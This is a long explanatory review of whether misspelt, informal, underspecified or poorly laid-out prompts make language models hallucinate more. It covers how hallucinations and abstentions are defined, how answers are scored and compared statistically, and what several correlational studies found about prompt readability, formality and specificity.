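# Does unstructured or ungrammatical prompting increase hallucination in large language models?

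## What counts as a loosely written prompt and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer questions. They sometimes produce falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent, confident prose as the rest of their output. Many users suspect that a model hallucinates more when the prompt (the message a user types to it) is full of typos, slang or half-finished thoughts.

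Some users blame poor results on how the prompt was written. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, participants frequently blamed themselves for not having written a better prompt, though they disagreed about what "better" meant. Some added more detail, while others split the task into short prompts because they thought Copilot missed things in long ones. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 computer engineering students, one of whom attributed hallucination to a prompt that is "not well-structured and clear".

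Scholars make similar statements. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) says that ambiguous or leading prompts may trigger hallucinations and that well-structured ones reduce uncertainty. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) list underspecified questions among the causes in their survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs*. A guide from the e-commerce company Shopify blames "idiomatic" prompts along with prompts that are vague or lack context. But idioms are a matter of style and missing context is a matter of content, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

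The belief is somewhat plausible at first, given how these models work. A model reads a prompt as a row of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. It uses the whole row to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the row and repeats the process. It learns to do this in pretraining, by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Further training then makes the model more helpful and removes some of its errors. Because the probabilities depend on the whole prompt, any change of wording, even a comma, can shift them. Only experiments can show whether the shift is ever big enough to turn a true answer into a false one.

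### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources or input. Fabrication is the narrower case in which the model invents something that does not exist, such as a source, a person or a software package. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chat models what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", both fabrications. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. This is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because Murakami and the prize both exist.

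Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. That research focused on perturbations, which are deliberate changes researchers make to the input to see how the output changes. Researchers have therefore linked hallucination to damaged input since the early days of the term, although a translation unrelated to its source is very different from a book invented by a chat model.

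Researchers commonly judge whether an output is false against one of two standards: facts about the world or a text that the user supplies. Suppose a user pastes in a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues observe that a researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because it is true. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text, as when a summary says a company beat analysts' forecasts but the article reported a miss. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the text neither supports nor rules out, and the addition may even be true. Some researchers reserve the word "hallucination" for errors against supplied evidence. *How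 Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows that usage and treats factual accuracy as a separate property. Results about typos may not carry over between tasks with a supplied text and tasks without one, because a supplied text puts the right answer in the prompt.

The words "states as fact" matter too. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only confident errors should be called hallucinations, since a reply that admits doubt gives the reader a reason to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work.

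Many experiments on wording measure only wrong answers, a wider class than hallucinations. A wrong letter in a multiple-choice test, a slip in long division and a program that won't run are all errors, but none of them need involve a made-up fact. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) defines a "mistake" as an error due to ambiguity or insufficient learning, and a hallucination as fluent, false output without support in the input or underlying knowledge. Under that definition, any error caused by an ambiguous prompt is a mistake, so the definition alone rules out ambiguous prompts as a cause of hallucination. It is therefore safer to classify a reply by what it contains and leave the cause open.

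Misreading a request is a separate kind of error. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) take the title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* from a test question. The answer key says Manchester City, but the model GPT-4o replied Leicester City. The Championship is also the name of the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played and which Manchester City left long ago, so the reply may well be a reasonable answer to a question the user did not mean. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found something similar in research agents, which are programs that search the web and write long reports. When they removed details from the request, the reports met the user's needs less well, but in the two systems whose citations they checked, the cited sources supported the claims about as often as before.

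A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or only asks for clarification. Graders can mistake these replies for errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two people graded answers to complete and incomplete questions. They agreed closely with each other but marked many requests for clarification as errors. A later audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them replies to incomplete questions. Without this correction, missing information would have looked far more harmful than it was. Models with similar accuracy can also have very different error rates if one abstains more often. On SimpleQA, a factual quiz, OpenAI reports 22% accuracy for one of its 2025 models and 24% for another, but the first declined about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second declined hardly any and got 75% wrong.

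Kim and colleagues add a test that comes close to checking whether wording causes hallucinations, as users suspect. They take a question that the model confidently gets wrong and rephrase it without changing its meaning. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and none of the answers expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. They used 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten are enough for fairly stable labels. Only semantic illusions could be caused by the wording, since no rephrasing corrects a confabulation. But a semantic illusion doesn't show that the original wording was bad. The paraphrases had to keep the original meaning but didn't have to be neater, and an error also counts as a semantic illusion if changing the instruction or the token sampling settings produces the right answer.

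### Four kinds of bad prompting

People use "badly written" to mean at least four things. The most visible is the surface error, a fault of spelling, grammar, punctuation or spacing that leaves the intended request recoverable. This excludes typos that hide the intended request, such as typing "Austria" when asking for the capital of Australia. "Austria" is spelt correctly, so no reader could tell that the person meant Australia.

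Informal style includes slang, abbreviations, chattiness and the clipped phrasing of text messages. It is a register, and whether it is a fault is a matter of taste. It can be hard to distinguish from surface errors ("u" for "you" could count as either), so it helps to check what an experimenter changed before relying on how the result is labeled.

An underspecified prompt lacks information needed to fix one correct answer, however well written it is. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example. Removing "in Pittsburgh" from "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" leaves a grammatical question that can't be answered without knowing where the user is. Huang and colleagues sort such questions into four types. The question may omit a necessary detail ("what's the capital?"). It may contain a term with several referents, such as "the Giants", which names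 both a football and a baseball team. It may leave the level of detail open, as when someone asks when a war started without specifying its political or military beginning. Or it may leave the standard open, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have several readings, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack information needed to solve them. Both count as underspecified here because both allow more than one answer.

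Even carefully written prompts are often underspecified. Huang and colleagues used a classifier that flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in four standard question sets as underspecified, though these figures are rough because it matched expert labels only 77% of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a developer's detailed instructions for a travel assistant, which set the task, the tone and several rules of conduct but leave open whether to remind users about visas. Wen and colleagues compared the first and final versions of 176 requests by three junior researchers, who had added information between versions. Of the first versions, 45% lacked limits of scope such as a period or place, 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked the user's preferences about the answer.

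A prompt is poorly laid out when, for example, the instruction sits in the middle of a long paragraph, a pasted article runs straight into the question about it, or six requests share one unbroken line. Every word may still be correct and every necessary fact present. "Unstructured" usually means this, but people also use it for prompts that leave out information. In practice, these defects often occur together, as when someone typing in a hurry omits both the capital letters and the name of the city they are asking about.

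### One question written five ways

These defects have different effects, as a question about the Nobel Prize in Chemistry shows. Marie Curie won the prize in 1911, and by 2025 eight women, including Curie, had won it in seven different years.

| Version | Wording | Years that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | 1911 |
| Misspelt | In wich year did Marie Curei win the Nobel Prise in Chemestry? | 1911 |
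| Ungrammatical | In which year Marie Curie have win Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | 1911 |
| Informal | Hey, quick one, what year did Marie Curie bag her chemistry Nobel? | 1911 |
| Clean, referent missing | In which year did she win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | 1911, 1935, 1964, 2009, 2018, 2020 or 2022 |

Anyone who knows English can turn the misspelt, ungrammatical and informal versions back into the clean one without any new information. Nobody can do that with the last version, even though its spelling and grammar are correct, because it omits the name needed to choose among seven possible years. If the conversation had already mentioned Curie, the same sentence would be complete, so what counts as missing depends on the model's whole context.

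Sadi and colleagues built their experiment on this operation. They removed the main referent from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They note that some of the shortened questions still narrow the answer a good deal, much as "she" rules out all the men here.

Replies to the last version also show how the outcomes differ. "1964" is true of Dorothy Hodgkin but wrong by the answer key, so it counts as a misread request. "Whom do you mean?" is an abstention. A reply of "1911" that cites a nonexistent biography would earn full marks for accuracy even though it contains a fabrication.

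### Three complaints in one

The popular claim is that careless prompts make a model invent content, add explanations nobody asked for, and switch to another language. Users often call all of these hallucination. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked their students how they recognize a hallucination, nearly a fifth of the comments about its signs mentioned replies that were trivial, overlong, too general or off the point, and one student named "over explaining something simple". Some of the technical literature uses the term just as broadly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, includes violating the user's instructions under "faithfulness hallucination", so an essay in reply to a request for one word would count. Liu and colleagues distinguish ignored instructions from false beliefs.

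Their narrower usage suits this question better because the three complaints (invented content, unrequested explanation and a switched language) can occur independently. An unrequested explanation may be entirely true. A reply in Portuguese to a question in English may also be accurate; its fault is language confusion, which means that some or all of a reply is in a language the user neither used nor asked for. Each complaint also needs its own check. To find invented content, someone has to compare claims with a reliable record or the supplied text. To find unrequested explanation, they compare the reply with the request, and to find a switched language, they only need to identify the language. There is no reason to expect one kind of bad writing to affect all three in the same way. A mangled name might plausibly affect the facts, and foreign-looking grammar might affect the choice of language.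 Four kinds of bad prompting and three complaints make twelve separate questions, and an experiment that adds typos to a multiple-choice test and counts right answers bears on at most one of them, and only indirectly.

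## How fabricated content is measured and compared across wordings

Researchers test whether badly written prompts make a model invent things by asking it the same questions in clean and damaged wording and counting the false replies to each. The result depends heavily on the scoring method. If the method tends to mark correct replies to damaged prompts as false, errors will appear to rise even when the model answered every question correctly.

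### Scoring an answer

Most experiments use an answer key that lists the accepted answers to each question. In the strictest method, exact matching, a program accepts a reply only if it is identical to an entry in the key. If the key lists "1911", the reply "She won it in 1911" fails. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared exact matching with human verdicts on 141 answers to factual questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers paraphrased the key, and for others the key was incomplete or partly wrong. Accepting any reply that contains a listed answer cut the rejections to 19 but let in two wrong answers. This looser rule would also accept "not 1911 but 1903", because the reply contains "1911" even though it denies that answer.

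String similarity gives partial credit for shared words or letters, so a wrong answer can score well if its text is close to the correct one. If the correct date is 12 March 1911, the reply "12 March 1912" is wrong but still gets credit for matching two of the three words.

Many recent studies use a second language model to judge whether a reply is correct, given the question and an answer key. A judge can recognize a paraphrase, but if the key is its only reference, it can reject correct answers that the key omits. Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 answers that were wrong according to the key but correct according to human annotators. Judges with only the key gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also had facts from an independent search gave 0.65 to 0.78. The table compares the errors of several methods, including Feng and colleagues' search-assisted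 judge, FactForm, on a larger set of answers.

| Scoring method | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the key | 1% | 82% |
| Word overlap with the key | 7% | 67% |
| Reply contains a listed answer | 6% | 28% |
| BEM, a small model trained to spot equivalent answers | 40% | 15% |
| Language model judge with the key only | 3% | 20% |
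| FactForm, a judge with the key and a search | 7% | 8% |

Other comparisons with human raters also find judges too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. In 10.8% of cases it failed an answer that people had passed, and in 0.9% it passed an answer that people had failed. Adding a second judge helps only partly, because both can make the same mistakes. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, shared about two-thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. Averaging several runs of the same judge reduces random variation but not its consistent mistakes.

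Human raters are the usual standard for checking all these methods, and researchers check the raters by measuring how often they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. But raters can agree because they make the same mistake. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the two raters reached a kappa of 0.853 even though they marked many requests for clarification as errors. Both raters scored 19 of these requests, and they agreed each time that the reply was a wrong answer. Comparing the labels with the written scoring rules exposed the mistake.

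A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans provide the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers, although each group's combined ratings were reliable.

Some studies combine several measures into one score. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge's yes-or-no verdict a weight of 0.6, a measure of similar spelling 0.3 and a measure of shared words 0.1, and applies a cut-off of 0.5. With these weights the judge decides every case, so the combined score is only as reliable as the judge. One verdict adds 0.6, which is above the cut-off, while the other adds nothing and leaves at most 0.4 from the other two measures.

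When comparing wordings, it matters more whether scoring errors fall mainly on one set of replies than how many there are. A judge that is equally harsh on both sets will blur the difference somewhat, but an experiment can tolerate that. Suppose a model answers "1911" to a clean question and "Assuming you mean Marie Curie, 1911" to the same question with a typo. Exact matching would count the second reply as a new error, even though both give the same correct answer.

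In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to seven models with 12 versions of the surrounding instructions. On a set of school science questions, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the versions when they scored it from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When a judge read the model's written replies instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. A carefully built program for comparing mathematical answers also gave stable results without a judge. Rigid scoring may therefore explain much of the great sensitivity to wording found in earlier studies, and typo experiments that rely on it deserve the same suspicion.

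A correct answer can come with an invented source, so grading answers as right or wrong, however accurately, does not count fabrications. Counting them requires identifying the things a reply names and checking that each exists, which takes much more work than grading.

### Counting abstentions

A model that declines every question never states a falsehood, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it gives no answers either. Researchers therefore report two figures:

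coverage = prompts answered ÷ all prompts

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ prompts answered

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when an automatic classifier should refuse to classify. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) stresses that neither figure is sufficient alone.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher gives a model 200 clean prompts. The model answers 196 and gets 60 wrong. Given damaged versions of the same prompts, it answers 140 and gets 63 wrong.

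| | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 196 | 140 |
| Wrong | 60 | 63 |
| Right | 136 | 77 |
| Coverage | 98% | 70% |
| Selective risk | 30.6% | 45% |
| Wrong answers per prompt | 30% | 31.5% |
| Right answers per prompt | 68% | 38.5% |

Selective risk rises by almost half, while wrong answers per prompt barely change. Selective risk is useful for judging how far to trust an answer the model has already given. Wrong answers per prompt measure how likely a careless message is to bring back a falsehood. For someone who wants the right answer, the relevant measure is in the last row, where the loss is largest. The user's suspicion that bad writing makes a model produce more falsehoods is closest to a claim about wrong answers per prompt, which hardly changed for this model. The model mostly replaced right answers with abstentions.

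Selective risk can also rise without any answer getting worse. If the model had merely declined 56 more questions, all of which it would have got right, it would still have given 60 wrong answers, but out of 140, for a selective risk of 42.9%. Changes in which questions the model answers could therefore account for most of the rise. The researcher can't tell from the totals whether this happened and has to compare the responses to each question under both wordings.

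### Comparing the same question in two wordings

In a paired design, the researcher asks the same model the same question in both wordings, so each question is its own control. Wang (2025) explains the advantage with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may just have had easier questions. The same gap would be better evidence of a difference in ability if both had taken the same exam.

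McNemar's test is the usual way to analyze such pairs when each answer is either right or wrong. In another invented example, 30 questions get a wrong answer only when damaged and 15 get a wrong answer only when clean. All the other pairs are right twice or wrong twice, and the test ignores them because they don't favor either wording. If damage made no difference, each of the 45 remaining pairs would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like 45 tosses of a fair coin. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

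(30 − 15)² ÷ (30 + 15) = 225 ÷ 45 = 5.0

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), below the usual 5% threshold.

Several versions of the test exist, and the choice can matter when a result is near the significance threshold. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) re-analyzed a trial with 161 patients and got p = 0.033 from the formula above and p = 0.053 from the "exact" version that textbooks often recommend for small samples. After comparing the versions in 9,595 scenarios, they concluded that the exact version is too conservative. They prefer a variant called mid-p, but also accept the simple formula if researchers can tolerate a false-alarm rate that sometimes slightly exceeds 5%.

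A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. The surplus of 15 errors is 7.5 percentage points if the experiment had 200 questions and 0.75 points if it had 2,000, yet the test gives 5.0 in both cases. The test also has no category for abstentions, so the researcher must either drop pairs that contain one or decide how to count them. And it assumes the pairs are independent. If a researcher puts 100 questions to five models, the five pairs from each question aren't independent, because one oddly worded question can produce an error in all five, so the 500 pairs carry less information than 500 separate questions would.

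### Reading an odds ratio

Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentages. The odds of an error are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. In the example with 200 prompts, the odds among attempted answers are 60 ÷ 136 = 0.44 for clean prompts and 63 ÷ 77 = 0.82 for damaged ones. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, about 1.85.

The risk of a wrong answer rose from 30.6% to 45%, which is a 47% increase, not the 85% a reader might infer from the odds ratio. Odds ratios are close to ratios of risk only when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, according to *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011). In the paper's example, 85% of patients survive on a drug, against 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio for survival is 2.43, but patients on the drug are only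 1.21 times as likely to survive. Language models often get a third or more of the questions in a hard test wrong, so reading their odds ratios as ratios of risk exaggerates differences substantially.

Researchers use odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no outcome for other factors, produces them. This adjustment can change the odds ratio a lot. Sadi and colleagues report 1.69 when all answers are pooled and 4.12 from a model that adjusts for each question's difficulty. Both are correct, but the larger one describes the change in odds for a given question. It tends to exceed the pooled one when some questions are much harder than others.

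The ratio for the same 400 replies also depends on how abstentions are counted. The figure of 1.85 leaves them out. Counting them as harmless, so that the odds compare wrong answers with all other replies, lowers the ratio to 1.07. Counting them as errors, as an ordinary accuracy score does, raises it to 3.39.

### Controls that a sound experiment needs

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a researcher asks each version of a prompt only once, some of the differences in the answers will come from this randomness rather than the wording. Asking each version several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Wang finds that it typically outweighs the noise from the choice of questions when the comparison is paired, meaning that results are compared question by question. On a set of 164 programming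 tasks, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison could distinguish them. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang was comparing models, but the same reasoning holds for two wordings given to one model. Some researchers instead make the model always choose its most probable token, which removes most of the randomness but shows only one of the answers a user might get.

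Comparing against a clean paraphrase is just as important, because any rewording changes some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a difference well within chance, so the 14.9% isn't evidence of a gender effect. They then revisited an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice. When they used paraphrases of matching size as the comparison, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

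Paraphrasing questions can change many individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on clean paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, and average accuracy usually moved by less than five points. One small model scored 16.9% on a set of trick questions both in the original wording and by majority vote across the paraphrases, yet the grade its answer received (right, wrong or not attempted) changed on 23% of them. So a finding that typos "changed 20% of answers" is not enough to show that typos reduce accuracy. To show that, a researcher has to find that the typos turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, and by a wider margin than a clean paraphrase of about the same size did. Comparing against a paraphrase also helps control for memorization, because a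 model may have seen a published test question during training, and any new wording, clean or not, takes away that advantage.

Researchers must also check that rewording a prompt hasn't changed its meaning. Faghih and colleagues had one model confirm that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second program test whether each version followed logically from the other. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases. Damaged prompts need at least as much care, because a program that swaps letters at random can turn one name into another or alter a date. Researchers could show people only the damaged version and ask them to restore the question. If they can't, the prompt has lost information, and any extra errors should be counted as evidence about underspecified prompts.

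Finally, the test should include questions the model can't answer as well as ones it can. Typos can hardly add falsehoods on questions the model always gets wrong, and they may not matter on very easy ones. Questions with no right answer measure fabrication more directly. For example, any plot a model gives for a nonexistent novel is invented, so researchers can count how often each wording produces one. Models differ widely on such tasks even when the wording is clean. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a test that left the correct option out of multiple-choice questions and allowed "none" as a reply. Eleven models still chose a false option between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Typos can't add many errors for a model near the top of that range, so the choice of model can determine whether the experiment finds an effect.

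### Why multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of fabrication

Much of the research on wording uses multiple-choice tests, which are easy to mark. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses only this format because free-form replies need a judge, which introduces its own errors. But a model that answers "C" hasn't invented anything, since the experimenter wrote all the false options. The usual format also doesn't let the model abstain, so a model that would have asked what the user meant has to pick a letter and may be marked wrong.

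The options also help the model in ways that an ordinary chat does not, because it can eliminate implausible options or work backwards from the choices given. On a reading test in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, models chose the right option 47% to 67% of the time with the passage removed, compared with 25% expected from blind guessing. Accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) when models had to compute an answer instead of choosing one. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), several chatbots answered a single day's news questions with and without options. Over 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without, though the chatbots' ranking stayed much the same.

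If the experiment has the right controls, a fall in multiple-choice accuracy after adding typos suggests that the typos made the model worse at finding the answer. In an open conversation, the same difficulty could lead the model to name a real but wrong person, invent one, or ask the user to repeat the question. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show which of these would happen.

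## Studies that correlate the wording of questions with wrong answers

Some researchers collect many prompts, score each one for properties such as readability, and check whether models make more errors on prompts with certain scores. This lets them cover far more prompts than they could rewrite by hand. But the design isn't paired, so the clear and unclear prompts are about different things, some harder to know than others. Four studies from 2023 to 2026 took this approach. They mostly link vague prompts to more errors, but their findings on prompt length conflict, and none counted spelling or grammar mistakes.

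### How formulas score a prompt

In *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023) scored prompts for readability, formality and concreteness. Their readability measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which dates from 1948 and depends only on the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

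Higher scores mean easier text. The formality score comes from Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*. It compares two groups of word classes, each counted as a percentage of all the words:

formality = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

*Measuring formality through word frequencies* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 1995) reports scores on this scale of about 40 for Dutch conversations and 68 for newspapers. To measure concreteness, Rawte and colleagues averaged ratings of the words in the prompt, from 1 for abstract words such as "justice" to 5 for words that name things people can see or touch, such as "apple". They took the ratings from an existing list of about 40,000 English words and phrases.

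Heylighen and Dewaele distinguish "surface" formality, attention to form for its own sake, from "deep" formality, which means avoiding ambiguity by spelling out the context. Their score is meant to measure deep formality, which has little to do with politeness or correct grammar. For example, "I'll see him tomorrow" becomes more formal as "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999", because a stranger could understand the second sentence without knowing who said it or when. In a later version, *Variation in the contextuality of language*, Heylighen and Dewaele (2002) presented the score as a measure of context-dependence. A low score can therefore mean that a prompt is chatty, lacks information, or both.

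The Nobel Prize question from earlier shows how different defects affect the formulas' scores. These scores were calculated from hand counts, with each misspelt word read as the one the user meant.

| Version | Reading ease | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75 | 75 |
| Misspelt | 75 | 75 |
| Ungrammatical | 73 | 73 |
| Informal | 75 | 50 |
| Clean, referent missing | 88 | 64 |

The spelling mistakes change neither score, and the grammar mistakes lower each by two points. Replacing "Marie Curie" with "she" lowers the formality score, but it gives the question the best Flesch readability score of the five versions because "she" is one short word. This is also the only version that nobody could answer with confidence.

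A sample probably needs a few hundred words for its formality score to be even minimally reliable, according to a warning from Heylighen and Dewaele quoted in the documentation for *formality*, a program that calculates the measure. Scores for single sentences are therefore only illustrations. Rawte and colleagues applied the measure to tweets. Their follow-up paper, *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2024), gives a score of 54.5 to an informal sentence about "the big thing in the corner" and 62 to a formal one describing a wooden cupboard with gold inlays. Counting the word classes by hand gives about 91 for the informal sentence and no more than 88 for the formal one, which reverses their order.

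### Readable, formal and concrete prompts

In the 2023 study, Rawte and colleagues prompted 15 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with 2,500 New York Times tweets about news events. Crowdworkers marked sentences in the output that contained invented people or places, false numbers or misread acronyms. Counting these errors comes closer to measuring what users mean by hallucination than a quiz score does. The researchers sorted the prompts into low, middle and high bands for each property and compared the bands.

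Models hallucinated less when prompts were more formal or more concrete. The results for readability were mixed, since easier prompts tended to do better but so did some difficult prompts that were also formal. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because the paper presents its results as plots without significance tests. The paper also doesn't explain why its four categories of hallucinated sentences add up to 36,400 when it gives the total as 36,910.

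The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for studying careless writing. A newspaper's tweets are edited, and presumably very few contain typos or the clipped phrasing of a text message. Even the least formal tweets may have been much tidier than what people type into a chatbot.

The paper's showcase example also changes more than the style. The original prompt is "Who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party?", and the model replies that the ships were British-owned. The reworded prompt is "Which American merchant owned the ship Dartmouth in the Boston Tea Party?", and the model now names Francis Rotch, an American merchant. The new prompt is more formal and concrete, as the paper says, but it also states that the owner was American, which is what the model had got wrong. By a hand count, the two questions score 78 and 83 for formality, so both fall in the study's top band. The added facts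 are much more likely to explain the better answer than the five-point difference in formality.

The 2024 follow-up used 21 models and tweets from the same newspaper. In it, Rawte and colleagues acknowledged that the three properties are not independent and that readability gives a weaker signal than the other two. They also reported that models handle prompts badly when the concreteness score exceeds 3.3. For the most concrete prompts, this contradicts the 2023 paper, which advised making prompts more concrete and counted scores of 3.5 and above as high.

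Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the same three properties in *The Dawn After the Dark*, but used human ratings instead of formulas. Raters scored each property from 1 ("very terrible") to 5 ("very satisfying") for about 1,000 questions from biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. ChatGPT answered the questions, and GPT-4 then split each answer into factual statements and judged whether each one was true. GPT-4's judgments matched human labels 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the domain. This method measures false statements, which is again close to hallucination in the ordinary sense.

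ChatGPT hallucinated less on questions that the raters found easier to read, more formal and more concrete. Unlike the formulas, human raters can notice a typo. Li and colleagues defined formality as appropriate tone and professionalism, including grammatical structure, so bad grammar could have lowered a question's rating. But the rating would then combine grammar with tone and word choice, which can't be separated afterwards.

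Some scores also have no questions in some domains, and the chart shows a hallucination rate of zero for them. Li and colleagues caution that other low bars reflect small numbers of questions. They had ChatGPT answer each candidate question three times and kept the questions whose answers differed most, since those were the most likely to produce hallucinations. This suits a difficult test, but it leaves out questions ChatGPT answers consistently, and wording may matter less for those.

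### Missing information and complicated sentences

The largest of the four studies is by Watson and colleagues, whose scoring formula came up earlier. They took 369,837 questions from 13 standard question sets and had GPT-4o check each for 17 features. One was lack of specificity, which means that the question leaves out a time, place or name, has several possible readings, or doesn't make the task clear. "Tell me about Tesla" lacks specificity because Tesla could mean the company, the cars or the stock. Another was answerability, which means that the question has a verifiable answer in the supplied text or in common knowledge and doesn't ask for an opinion or a forecast.

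GPT-4o also wrote six paraphrases of each question and answered those instead of the original. The paraphrasing was partly meant to reduce the chance that the model had memorized a question along with its answer. A question was labeled "safe" if none of the six answers were wrong, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if four or more were.

These labels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so Watson and colleagues used an ordinal logistic model. The model looks at two dividing lines, one between safe and borderline and one between borderline and risky. For each line it estimates the odds that a question falls on the worse side:

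log odds of falling above a line = sum of the coefficients for the question's features − the threshold for that line

Each line has its own threshold, but a feature has the same coefficient at both. The coefficient for lack of specificity is 0.868, so this feature multiplies the odds of a worse label at either line by 2.38 (the odds ratio, *e*^0.868). If a specific question has a 25% chance of being risky, or odds of 0.33, the model predicts odds of 0.79, or a 44% chance, for a question that lacks specificity but is otherwise the same.

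The table gives odds ratios for several features. The last column comes from a separate analysis that compared questions that were similar in their other features, accounting for the question set and format. Its ranges cover two methods of comparison.

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio for a worse label | Adjusted change in the chance of a "risky" label |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | +20 to +21 points |
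| Complex clauses | 1.76 | +8 to +10 points |
| Pronoun or similar word with no clear referent | 1.24 | +6 to +7 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | +1 to +1.5 points |
| Answerability | 0.33 | no estimate |

The last column matters because the model used to calculate the odds ratios does not control for where each question came from. When GPT-4o was given a passage containing the answer, 8% of questions were risky, compared with 45% when it was given neither a passage nor answer options. Some of the questions appeared in both formats. One of the paper's examples, "Where did this pattern come from?", may be clear next to the right passage but impossible to answer without it. A feature that is common in the harder format will be associated with risk even if it has no effect. But the adjusted gap for unspecific questions is still about 20 points, so differences in format can't fully explain the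 association.

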